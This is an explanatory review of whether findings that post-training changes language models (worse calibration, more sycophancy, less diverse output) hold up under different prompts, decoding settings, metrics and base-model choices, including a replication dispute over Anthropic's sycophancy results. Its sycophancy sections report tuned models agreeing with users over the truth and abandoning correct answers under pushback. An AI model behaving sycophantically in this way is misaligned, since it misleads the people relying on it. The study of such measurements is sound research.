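# How robust are claims that post-training changes a language model? Sensitivity analysis for comparisons of base and tuned models

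## What a comparison of base and tuned models claims, and what can change it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. In the first phase, pretraining, developers train it on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the training that follows, and it turns the base model into an assistant, called the tuned model here. Many papers report that post-training has drawbacks. They find that tuned models are worse calibrated (their confidence matches their accuracy less well), more sycophantic (they side with the user over the truth) or less varied in what they write. Each of these papers compares a base model with a tuned one. The size of the difference, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the researchers set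 up the comparison, and some published results have reversed on other models or against another baseline.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the change with two prompts. The first asks for the capital of France. A base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since it extends the pattern of a quiz, while a tuned model answers that it is Paris. The second is an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, given to Llama 3.1 405B Base and to Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model that the Allen Institute for AI made from it. Both name George W. Bush. The base model then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights, while Tülu 3 adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops. A grader who checks only for the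 name will miss this large difference between the responses.

Post-training mostly uses three methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model example prompts with the desired responses and train it, still by next-token prediction, to reproduce the responses. Preference optimization uses judgments of which of two responses is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model, a second network that scores any response, to these judgments. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) fits the language model directly to the judged pairs, without a reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the third method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward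 model with a program that checks the answer, for example to a math problem.

Developers combine these methods in very different amounts. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 10,000 examples for SFT and about 30,000 prompts each for the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. DeepSeek R1 centered on large-scale reinforcement learning, with SFT before and after it. For several 2026 models, developers trained a set of specialists (nine for Kimi K3) and distilled them into one student. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, also counts process supervision, verifier-guided methods and distillation as post-training. The claim "post-training reduces diversity" therefore doesn't specify which methods were used, or how much of each.

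Post-training methods also differ in their effects. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 7B, a model whose makers published every intermediate checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). The versions trained with SFT, DPO and RLVR kept 34% and 38% of the base model's diversity in meaning, while versions trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93%.

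A base model may already have been trained on assistant-like text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens, between pretraining and the finished base model, that deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning. In a test of that material, the base model's average math score was 48.7 with it and 43.1 without it. Olmo 3 Base has therefore never been trained as an assistant in the usual sense, but it has been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text, and a comparison that starts from it will miss whatever effect that text has already had.

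### The claim as a difference

Written out, a claim about post-training is a subtraction:

$$\Delta_s = m_s(\text{tuned}) - m_s(\text{base})$$

Here *m* is the score for some property, and *s* is the specification, one complete set of choices for running the comparison. A positive difference means the tuned model is worse when *m* is a calibration error, whereas a loss of diversity gives a negative difference. The subscript matters most here because abstracts and citations tend to omit it.

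One choice in *s* is which model to use as the "before" model. The natural candidate is the pretrained checkpoint from which developers made the target, which *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the target's "own-base" model. This checkpoint is not always available. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, and *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) had to leave Microsoft's Phi-4 out of its base–tuned comparison for the same reason. Even when a base model exists, the training in question may have started from a different model. SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct began from the SFT checkpoint of its sibling, Olmo 3 Think, so the difference between Olmo 3 Base and Olmo 3 Instruct includes the effect of training on roughly 2.3 million reasoning traces.

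Another choice is the prompt, including the chat template, the fixed markup that labels text as coming from the user or the assistant. Developers train the tuned model, but usually not the base model, on text in this markup. The two remaining choices, decoding and the measure, require some formulas to explain.

### Decoding: temperature, top-p and greedy

At each step a language model assigns a number, the logit, to every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule then turns those numbers into a choice. With logits *u* and temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is

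$$p_i = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/T)}$$

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens with logits 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the more probable token has a probability of 0.88. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 sharpens the distribution and raises that probability to 0.97, while raising the temperature to 2 flattens the distribution and lowers it to 0.73. Greedy decoding, the limit as the temperature goes to zero, always takes the most probable token. It gives the same text on every run, apart from numerical noise, so the base model has no diversity across repeated samples for tuning to reduce.

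*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p, or nucleus, sampling, which cuts off the unlikely tail. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, rescales those probabilities to sum to 1 and samples from the set. If four tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05 and *p* is 0.8, the first two are kept, with new probabilities of about 0.71 and 0.29. The paper worked with GPT-2, a base model. Searching for the most probable text produced repetitive loops, and sampling without a cutoff produced text that drifted into incoherence. This incoherence matters for every diversity comparison, because text that is incoherent in a different way each time also counts as varied.

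Using the same sampling settings for every model can match the usual conditions for some models but not others. Karouzos and colleagues sampled from all their models at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Ettinger and colleagues use these values to evaluate their tuned models, whereas the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. The choice is defensible and holds the decoder constant, but it measures the base model at a temperature its developers don't recommend.

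### Three scores

**Calibration.** A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\bigr|$$

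Take a hundred invented answers in three bins:

| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.115. If the same hundred answers are put into a single bin, the ECE falls to 0.035, the difference between the mean confidence of 0.785 and the accuracy of 0.75. It falls because the model's underconfidence on some answers now offsets its overconfidence on others.

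Papers differ more in how they define "confidence" than in how many bins they use. Luo and colleagues use the probability of the model's top-ranked option. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, score the probabilities of all four options of a multiple-choice question, so three quarters of the judgments concern wrong answers. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) derives confidence from the probability of a label that the model writes out freely. All three report the result as ECE. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B has an ECE of 0.066 in the multiple-choice test of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues and 0.396 in the intent-classification test. The tasks also differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the measure, but subtracting a tuned model's score in one paper from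 a base model's score in the other would give a meaningless result.

**Sycophancy.** There are two basic scores. The agreement rate is the share of responses that take the user's side after the user states a view and asks a question with two possible stances. If the items are balanced, the neutral value is one half. A response counts as agreement even if the model would have taken that side anyway. The rate of changed answers is how often a correct answer to a factual question becomes wrong after the user pushes back. Only questions the model first got right count, so a base model and its tuned version are scored on somewhat different questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses both scores and discards incoherent output, which base models produce more often. This is sensible, but it means that a base model's rate describes only its coherent responses.

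**Diversity.** Draw *n* responses to one prompt. A separate network turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. With *d* as the distance between two responses (one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings), *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026) gives the standard score as the mean over all pairs:

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}$$

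If the distances between three stories are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, their average pairwise distance is 0.4. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) found many differently named measures that reduce to this kind of average. They differ in whether they compare strings of words, syntax trees or embeddings. A diversity score can also depend on the number of samples, *n*. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports that one of its scores fell as *n* grew, with the model unchanged, so a comparison has to hold *n* fixed.

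Post-training can make a model's responses more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On a creative-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that the distance in meaning between responses fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in Olmo 3 Think, while a score based on distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Whether post-training made this model's stories less diverse therefore depends on which kind of diversity is meant. Diversity of meaning seems more relevant for most purposes, but someone who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

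### Three ways to fail

A claim can fail to be robust because the effect changes size, because it vanishes or because it reverses. These have different consequences.

Some evaluation choices change the size of the difference between base and tuned models but not its direction. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without its chat template. Its ECE exceeded the base model's by 0.051 without the template and by 0.100 with it. Both results support the claim that tuning worsens calibration, but quoting the larger figure as the effect of training would count the template's effect as part of it. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026), which scores how well a model's preferences match a reference ranking, also found much larger margins for two tuned Qwen2.5 models when the chat template was on, but the tuned model stayed ahead of its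 base at every model size.

An effect can vanish when the comparison model changes. Suppose that the claim is that preference optimization makes SmolLM3, a small open model, agree with its users. Yang and colleagues measured 71.4% agreement in the base model and 91.8% after preference optimization, an apparent effect of 20 points. The SFT checkpoint, from which preference optimization started, already stood at 91.8%. The effect of the stage that the claim names is zero. (Most of the rise came even earlier, in midtraining, so blaming SFT would be wrong as well.)

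A small test can miss an effect that is still present. With 50 questions and an accuracy near one half, the standard error of each model's score is about 7 percentage points, so a real difference of 5 points will often go undetected. Scores on larger benchmarks also vary between runs. Ettinger and colleagues reran their evaluations and found an average standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. To show that an effect has disappeared, a study needs a confidence interval that is narrow and contains zero.

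Reversal is the most serious case, and what it means depends on which choice caused it. If changing the measure reverses the result, the claim may have used one word for two properties. Yang and colleagues report that, from base to final model, Tülu 3 8B's rate of agreement rose from 72.1% to 93.5%, while its rate of changing right answers to wrong ones fell from 59.0% to 45.7%. The model echoed opinions more often and gave up correct answers less often, so "more sycophantic" describes only the first change. If changing the models reverses the result, the effect is probably specific to particular training recipes. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* found worse calibration after tuning in five of eight pairs and better calibration in three, including Qwen2.5-3B, whose expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.220 to 0.085. Neither kind of reversal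 makes the original measurement false, but the claim then has to state which measure or models it holds for.

### Did the training cause it, or do the two models merely differ?

A comparison of base and tuned models might answer either of two questions, and papers switch between them. The descriptive question is whether two released models differ as people use them. Someone choosing between the models for a survey simulation needs to know only this. Each model can run in its usual format, and everything that differs between them is part of the answer. The causal question is whether a given piece of training produced the difference, and answering it requires two models that are alike in everything else.

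Comparing a released base model with its official tuned version usefully keeps the architecture and pretraining data fixed, which is why *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) uses such pairs. At best, the comparison isolates the combined effect of every post-training stage and dataset, without showing which of them caused a difference. So the claim in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) that such a pair directly isolates the effect of alignment seems too strong. Tuning also tends to change the format of a model's answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models use written-out reasoning, tried to compare Gemma-2-9B with its tuned version but dropped the comparison because the method needed answers in numbered steps, which the model writes reliably only after tuning. Any difference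 would have mixed a change in reasoning with a change in layout.

### Why no setting is neutral

The obvious remedy is to treat both models alike, and one way to do that is to give both a plain prompt without a template. *LLM DNA* (2025) recommends this as fairer because it improved accuracy by 1–3% in identifying related models. That supports using plain prompts to trace ancestry, but it is hardly a reason to think that a tuned model shows its ordinary behavior without the markup it always has in use. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) also gave both kinds of model the same sentence-completion prompt as a deliberate control, but conceded that this might be unfair to the tuned ones. A follow-up retested 21 of the tuned models in their own templates.

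The other way is to give both models the template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) tried this with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and got gibberish. A related experiment in the Olmo 3 report shows that the resulting scores can be misleading. When Ettinger and colleagues put the special tokens of a chat template into midtraining data, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, dropped from 49.43 to 0. When they wrote the same template in ordinary text, the score was 46.02. The model trained on the special tokens had begun to emit them in its answers, and the program that extracts the answers could no longer read them, so the score of 0 was not evidence that the model had forgotten arithmetic.

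The remaining option is to give each model its native format, which changes the weights and the prompt at once. Developers did not build base models to answer questions or tuned models to run without their template, so every option either is unnatural for one of the models or gives the two models different prompts. Researchers can still find out how much the choice affects the comparison. *As a Language Model* (2026) switches the template on and off to separate what is in the weights from what the format brings out.

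Shapira and colleagues did this with 120 pairs and 10,050 decisions that people had made in bargaining and other repeated games. They asked which model's probabilities correlated better with the human choices. In native formats, the base model won 9.7 comparisons for every one it lost. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 with plain text for both models and 5.3 to 1 with the chat template for both. Format therefore changed the size of the base models' advantage but not its direction. Changing the task reversed the result, with tuned models winning by 4.1 to 1 on games played only once. The template result also depends partly on the measure. Shapira and colleagues read off the probabilities of a few decision words instead of letting the models write, and they dropped any pair in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on those words. If the template reduced a base model to gibberish, its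 pair would most likely have been excluded.

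## First claims, from released pairs of models

Most claims about what post-training does come from comparing a developer's released base model with its official tuned version. Researchers download both and run the same test on each. This requires no training, and anyone can repeat it. The two best-known claims, that post-training makes models overconfident and that it makes them predictable, come mostly from these comparisons.

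### GPT-4 before and after

The calibration claim comes largely from one pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI gave GPT-4 part of MMLU and plotted the probability the model assigned to each of the four answer letters, in bins, against how often those answers were correct. For the base model, the bins lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007. After post-training, the ECE on the same questions was 0.074.

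OpenAI didn't disclose the training data or method, and it never made the base model generally available. Outsiders therefore couldn't rerun the comparison with another prompt or find out which part of the training caused the difference. OpenAI also didn't report whether a different temperature would have removed the difference, although Kadavath and colleagues had found in 2022 that changing the temperature largely fixed the problem in an RLHF model at Anthropic.

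In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) state that instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) and RLHF hurt calibration, citing the GPT-4 report. They also reviewed the public documentation of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Their general claim therefore rests on one model from 2023, partly because developers have stopped publishing calibration results.

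### Why a base model might be calibrated at all

OpenAI's plots concern the probability of a single letter. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked whether models are also calibrated when they answer in free text, and proposed a reason why base models should be. They put each question to a model 50 times at temperature 1 and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.70, and the model is counted as right if Paris is the correct answer.

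The argument starts from the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A loss is proper if the way to minimize it, on average, is to report the true probabilities. Pretraining uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed, and this loss is proper. Suppose that a set of questions has two possible answers each, and that a model puts 0.7 on its favorite, which is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is higher than if it had put 0.6 on the favorite:

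$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696 \qquad\qquad -0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

Overconfidence therefore costs the model something in training, and a small correction would remove the cost. For free text, Nakkiran and colleagues define the correction over whole responses. With *p(z)* as the probability of response *z*, and *c* as the model's confidence on the question, the corrected model is

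$$\tilde p(z) \propto \begin{cases} p(z)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ belongs to the largest group}\\ p(z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where τ is any function that says how far to raise or lower each level of confidence. To bring 0.7 down to 0.6, τ(0.7) has to be about −0.44. That multiplies every Paris-type response by 0.64, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 does the rest. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no correction of this form lowers its loss.

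The remaining two steps are less secure. One is an assumption, taken from earlier work on classifiers, that pretraining makes every easily learned improvement. It is plausible and has some partial proofs. The other concerns which corrections are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so to make answers that mean Paris less likely, it has to adjust its first token. It can do that only if it can tell from the question alone how likely it is to end up saying Paris, in whatever phrasing. This seems reasonable for the capital of France, but not for a math problem that the model works out in writing, because the model has no answer until it has done the work.

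This implies that base models should be calibrated when they answer in a word or a sentence, and that SFT should preserve calibration, since it uses the same loss. It gives no reason to expect calibration, even from a base model, under chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the answer. Nor does it give a reason to expect calibration after RLHF, DPO or RLVR, because none of these minimizes cross-entropy on a fixed set of texts.

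In the two-answer example, a reward instead pushes the model's confidence in its favorite answer toward 1, while that answer's accuracy stays at 0.6. If the model gives the favorite 60% of the time and the alternative 40%, and each is right at that rate, it earns a reward on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of questions. If it always gives the favorite, it earns a reward on 60%. A penalty for moving away from the starting model partly limits this shift toward full confidence. The theory gives no reason to expect such models to be calibrated, but it doesn't imply that they must be miscalibrated.

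### What the tests of the theory found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of math problems and two of factual questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered briefly. More accurate base models were no better calibrated. Many tuned models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident.

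Written-out reasoning also worsened the base models' calibration, but in the opposite direction, making them underconfident on math problems. The correct number nearly always got the most votes among the 50 attempts, but often by a weak plurality. For example, if it gets 30 of the 50 votes on every problem, confidence is 0.6 and accuracy is 1. On GSM8K, the tuned models were also underconfident when they reasoned first. The claim that base models are calibrated and tuned models are overconfident therefore holds for short answers, but not when models reason before answering, which is a very common way of using them.

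The most direct test of the mechanism used only base models. For each of five Qwen2.5 base models, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's final answers. The models were well calibrated where the add-on succeeded and had high calibration error where it failed, which was mostly when they wrote out their reasoning. This supports the theory better than comparing more pairs of base and tuned models could, though it comes from one model family and one set of problems.

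The evidence about which training method harms calibration is weaker and comes from three checkpoints: Mistral-7B, a version of it after SFT, and a version after SFT and DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the SFT version and the base model were better calibrated, as the theory predicts. Nakkiran and colleagues put the example questions into the chat template for tuned models and into plain text for base models, so the comparison between the base and SFT versions also involves a change of format. The comparison between the SFT and DPO versions does not, but it still covers only one model lineage. The abstract's statement that reinforcement learning "systematically breaks" calibration is also stronger than the claim in the body of the paper, which is that it can break calibration.

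The larger comparison isn't strictly between pairs either, because the tuned set includes Phi-4 and Ministral 8B, which have no counterparts in the base set. The base models in the 650 evaluations come from only four developers, so many of the evaluations test the same few training recipes at different model sizes.

### Asking the model for a number

Measuring confidence differently gives a different result for the same pairs. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and official tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice benchmarks. They first measured confidence using the probabilities of the answer options. Calibration was worse after tuning in all nine comparisons, though by very different amounts. For Llama on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) rose from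 8.0% to 8.5%. For Qwen on MMLU, it rose from 4.4% to 21.3% while accuracy barely changed (71.8% and 71.7%), so tuning had increased the model's confidence without improving its accuracy.

They then showed each model its selected answer and asked for the probability that it was correct, as a number between 0 and 1. On this measure, tuning improved calibration in six comparisons and worsened it in three. The figures for Llama suggest why:

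| Llama 3.1 8B, base → tuned | Accuracy (%) | Mean stated confidence (%) | ECE of stated confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 82.2 → 82.2 | 49.2 → 90.4 | 33.0 → 8.5 |
| MMLU | 64.1 → 68.4 | 48.2 → 91.8 | 16.6 → 23.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8 → 75.9 | 46.8 → 91.1 | 24.0 → 15.9 |

The base model's stated confidence averages a little under 50% on every benchmark, and the tuned model's a little over 90%, however difficult the questions are. The tuned model scores better on calibration where its accuracy happens to be closer to 90% than the base model's is to 50%, and worse on MMLU, where it isn't. This hardly shows that the tuned model is better calibrated, but it still contradicts the simple claim that tuning makes confidence less accurate. It also shows how much the comparison depends on asking a base model to state its confidence, which no one trained it to do.

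### Random numbers, games and poems

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) make the clearest statement of the claim that tuned models are predictable. They compared Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions: Meta's Llama Instruct and the Tülu 3 models after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning.

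In the first test, researchers asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers. The tuned models favored 7, and Llama Instruct gave it most of the time. The base model's most common answer was also 7, but its answers were spread far more evenly. The tuned models' chi-squared distance from a uniform distribution was roughly ten times the base model's or more. The bias seems to begin in pretraining and become much stronger with tuning. The larger models, including the base models, did worse than the smaller ones.

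Asking for ten numbers in a row produced an exception at 70 billion parameters. At 8 billion, the base model was still the most even, with a chi-squared value of 13.9 against 52.3 to 129.1 for the tuned versions. At 70 billion, all three Tülu models were more even than the base model, with values of 18.3, 21.8 and 22.9 against 29.2, because they avoided repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain no repeat only about once in 650 tries, yet sequences without repeats were the most common kind from every tuned model. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, as a true random process's would. A sequence that uses ten of the eleven numbers once each is very even but not at all random, so a lower chi-squared value here does not mean more random output.

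West and Potts also had the models play two games against a program that could read their probabilities and always chose the best reply to the likeliest move. In rock paper scissors, a player who picks at random breaks even against such an opponent. In hide and seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched one. The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

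| | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model does best in every column, by at least 40 points in hide and seek, but it still falls well short of random play. In rock paper scissors, its most likely move usually had a probability near one half, compared with one third under random play. The 70B Llama Instruct became almost fully predictable in some rounds. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

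The evidence on creativity is much smaller. Three of the 70B models (the base model, Llama Instruct and the full Tülu) each wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics, and people compared the poems two at a time. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics. If all the poems had been equally original, that would happen about once in 81 tries, so the result is probably not luck, but it rests on four winning poems. The base model never won on pleasantness and won once on overall preference, where its poems had the lowest median rank. The paper's title says base models "beat" tuned ones, which for poetry holds if the measure is originality but not if it is preference. The title also refers to "base models" in general, but the experiments used one base family and two developers' recipes.

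### Pairs that point the other way

If tuning concentrates probability on a few answers, tuned models should do worse at any task that requires a spread of answers. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* tests this by comparing the probabilities that models give to survey answers with the real distribution in the United States, for example the share of people of a given age, sex and education who have used marijuana. In five families (Mistral 7B, Llama 3 at two sizes, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek 7B), the tuned model's average score over 94 tasks was at least as high as its base model's. After tuning, the score rose from zero on a number of tasks and fell on fewer, some of them in the DeepSeek and Gemma families.

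The scoring rule makes this a weaker counterexample than it first appears. With *D* as the distance between the model's distribution and the real one, the score is

$$S = 100 \times \max\left(1 - \frac{D_{\text{model}}}{D_{\text{baseline}}},\ 0\right)$$

The baseline is either equal probability for every answer or complete certainty in the more common one, whichever is closer to the truth. Any model that does worse than the baseline gets zero, so the score would not change if tuning took a model from slightly worse than the baseline to far worse. This matters because scores were low throughout, and the best tuned model averaged only 17 out of 100 when the task was to answer the survey question. The paper's main text cautiously concludes that tuning makes no substantial difference.

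When a model is asked for random numbers and the right distribution is uniform, a base model gets credit for spreading its probability widely, whether or not it knows anything. The survey benchmark gives no credit for an even spread, so a model has to know something about the population to score at all. That may be why the base models' advantage disappears on the survey benchmark. It suggests that tuning reduces how widely a model spreads its probability but has little effect on its knowledge of distributions.

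Proskurina and colleagues also found mixed results when they had each model write five explanations for every answer. Tuned models' explanations overlapped more with one another in all nine comparisons. The share of distinct word pairs in the five explanations, a common measure of lexical richness, fell in six comparisons and rose in three. Tuned models wrote longer explanations and sometimes chose different answers from their base versions, so Proskurina and colleagues repeated the analysis on CommonsenseQA, using only questions where both versions chose the same answer and cutting the explanations to equal length. The increase in overlap was smaller but still statistically significant. Qwen's non-overlap score fell by 0.080 in the full comparison and 0.036 in the matched one, and Llama's fell by 0.041 and 0.012. Differences in length and choice of answer may therefore explain much of the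 apparent loss of diversity, although the matched comparison also drops some of the questions.

### What a released pair cannot show

Meta tuned Llama Instruct with SFT, DPO and rejection sampling, in which developers generate several responses and keep the best for training. The tuned 70B model scored 89 points lower than the base model at hide and seek, but nobody can tell from this pair how much each method contributed to the drop, because the tuned model was trained with all three.

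The Tülu models show that guessing which training stage caused a change could be misleading. At 8 billion parameters, SFT accounts for 52 of the 89 points lost at hide and seek, DPO for 32 and reinforcement learning for 5. In rock paper scissors, the same stages account for losses of about 4, 10 and 5 points, so the largest loss comes from DPO instead of SFT. This breakdown still combines the effect of each method with the effect of the data used in that stage, and separating them requires training runs that vary only one ingredient.

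The post-training data are also secret for most pairs. The Allen Institute published the training data for Tülu 3, but the developers of all three pairs in Proskurina and colleagues' study released weights without the post-training data. On MMLU, tuning raised the ECE computed from option probabilities by 17 points for Qwen and by 5 for Llama. The difference might come from the amount of preference optimization, multiple-choice questions in the training set, or the chat template, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found can add to overconfidence by itself. Outsiders can test the effect of the template but can't inspect the data.

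Finally, the tuned model may not have been trained from the base model that researchers compare it with, and a shared name is weak evidence that it was. Nakkiran and colleagues' set of tuned models includes Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released only as a tuned model. Anyone who wants to compare it with a base model has to use Llama 3.1 70B and assume that Llama 3.3 was trained from it. If that assumption is wrong, the comparison will still show a difference, because unrelated models differ too.

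## Repeating a claim on other models, and comparisons with the wrong base model

The disputes over two early claims about RLHF are unusually well documented. One claim was that large base models already side with the user and that RLHF hardly changes this. The other was that RLHF makes a model's output narrow and repetitive. People repeated the tests of both claims on other models, got different results and argued publicly about the reasons, often with replies from the original experimenters. The models date from 2023 or earlier and have long been replaced, but the errors are still easy to make, partly because it has become harder to say what a base model is.

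### Do base models already agree with the user?

Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt opened with a short biography in which the user stated an opinion, for instance about whether research on text generation is on the wrong track. The user then asked for the model's view and offered two options, so a neutral model would agree with the user half the time.

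Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size and changed little with the number of RLHF steps. The largest model strongly favored the user's answer even before any RLHF. Perez and colleagues thought this worrying but perhaps to be expected, since much online conversation takes place between people with similar views. In their view, RLHF fails to remove sycophancy that pretraining has already produced.

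The effect of RLHF also varied with model size. At the largest size, the base model agreed somewhat less than the RLHF models, while at 22 billion parameters agreement fell as RLHF training continued. People have cited this result differently, sometimes within one paper. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) write in one section that Perez and colleagues showed that RLHF increases sycophancy, and in a later section that they showed RLHF doesn't reduce sycophancy and sometimes increases it. The later description is closer to the data.

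The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist found the result for base models odd. The prompt labeled the speakers "Human" and "Assistant" and gave no other information about the assistant, so a well-calibrated predictor of text had little reason to be confident that this assistant would agree. A quick test on OpenAI's models, with 200 to 400 questions for each, gave very different results:

| Model | Training | Agreement with the user (%) | 5th–95th percentile |
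|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | base | 49 | 47–52 |
| code-davinci-002 | base | 57 | 55–60 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53 | 51–55 |
| text-davinci-001 | FeedME | 60 | 57–63 |
| text-davinci-002 | FeedME | 95 | 93–96 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 93 | 90–95 |

FeedME is OpenAI's name for SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model responses that labelers gave the top rating. The two base models are at or slightly above one half, and training method poorly predicts the other models' results. Text-davinci-002 differs by 35 points from text-davinci-001, which is also a FeedME model, but is almost level with text-davinci-003, which was trained with a different method. Nostalgebraist suspected that OpenAI had changed its feedback data between models, which would be consistent with these results, but OpenAI never published the data.

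The cleaner rerun, nostalgebraist's *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), reached the same conclusion and added two newly released base models. Leo Gao of OpenAI then reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4, on 1,000 questions. The rerun doesn't include code-davinci-002, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from that model, so the most important comparison for those two, 57% before tuning and 93% to 95% after, comes only from the quick test. A few hundred questions are enough to show a gap that large.

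### Three explanations that failed

Readers proposed several reasons why Anthropic's base models and OpenAI's might only appear to differ. One of the Anthropic paper's authors pointed to a difference in scoring. Anthropic had counted the share of questions on which the user's answer was the more probable one, whereas nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the user's answer. A model that gives the user's answer a probability of 0.55 on every question scores 55% by the average and 100% by the count. But when nostalgebraist recomputed the results Anthropic's way, they were very similar to the original ones. The OpenAI base models favored the user's answer on some questions and the opposite answer on nearly as many, rather than slightly favoring the user's answer on every question.

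Another reader noticed that Anthropic's prompt ended with the start of the assistant's answer, "I believe the best answer is", and nostalgebraist's didn't. Adding these words raised davinci's score from 53.7% to 56.7% and lowered that of davinci-002, one of the new base models, from 53.5% to 52.6%. Both changes are smaller than the shift in davinci's score between nostalgebraist's own two runs, from 49% to 53.7%.

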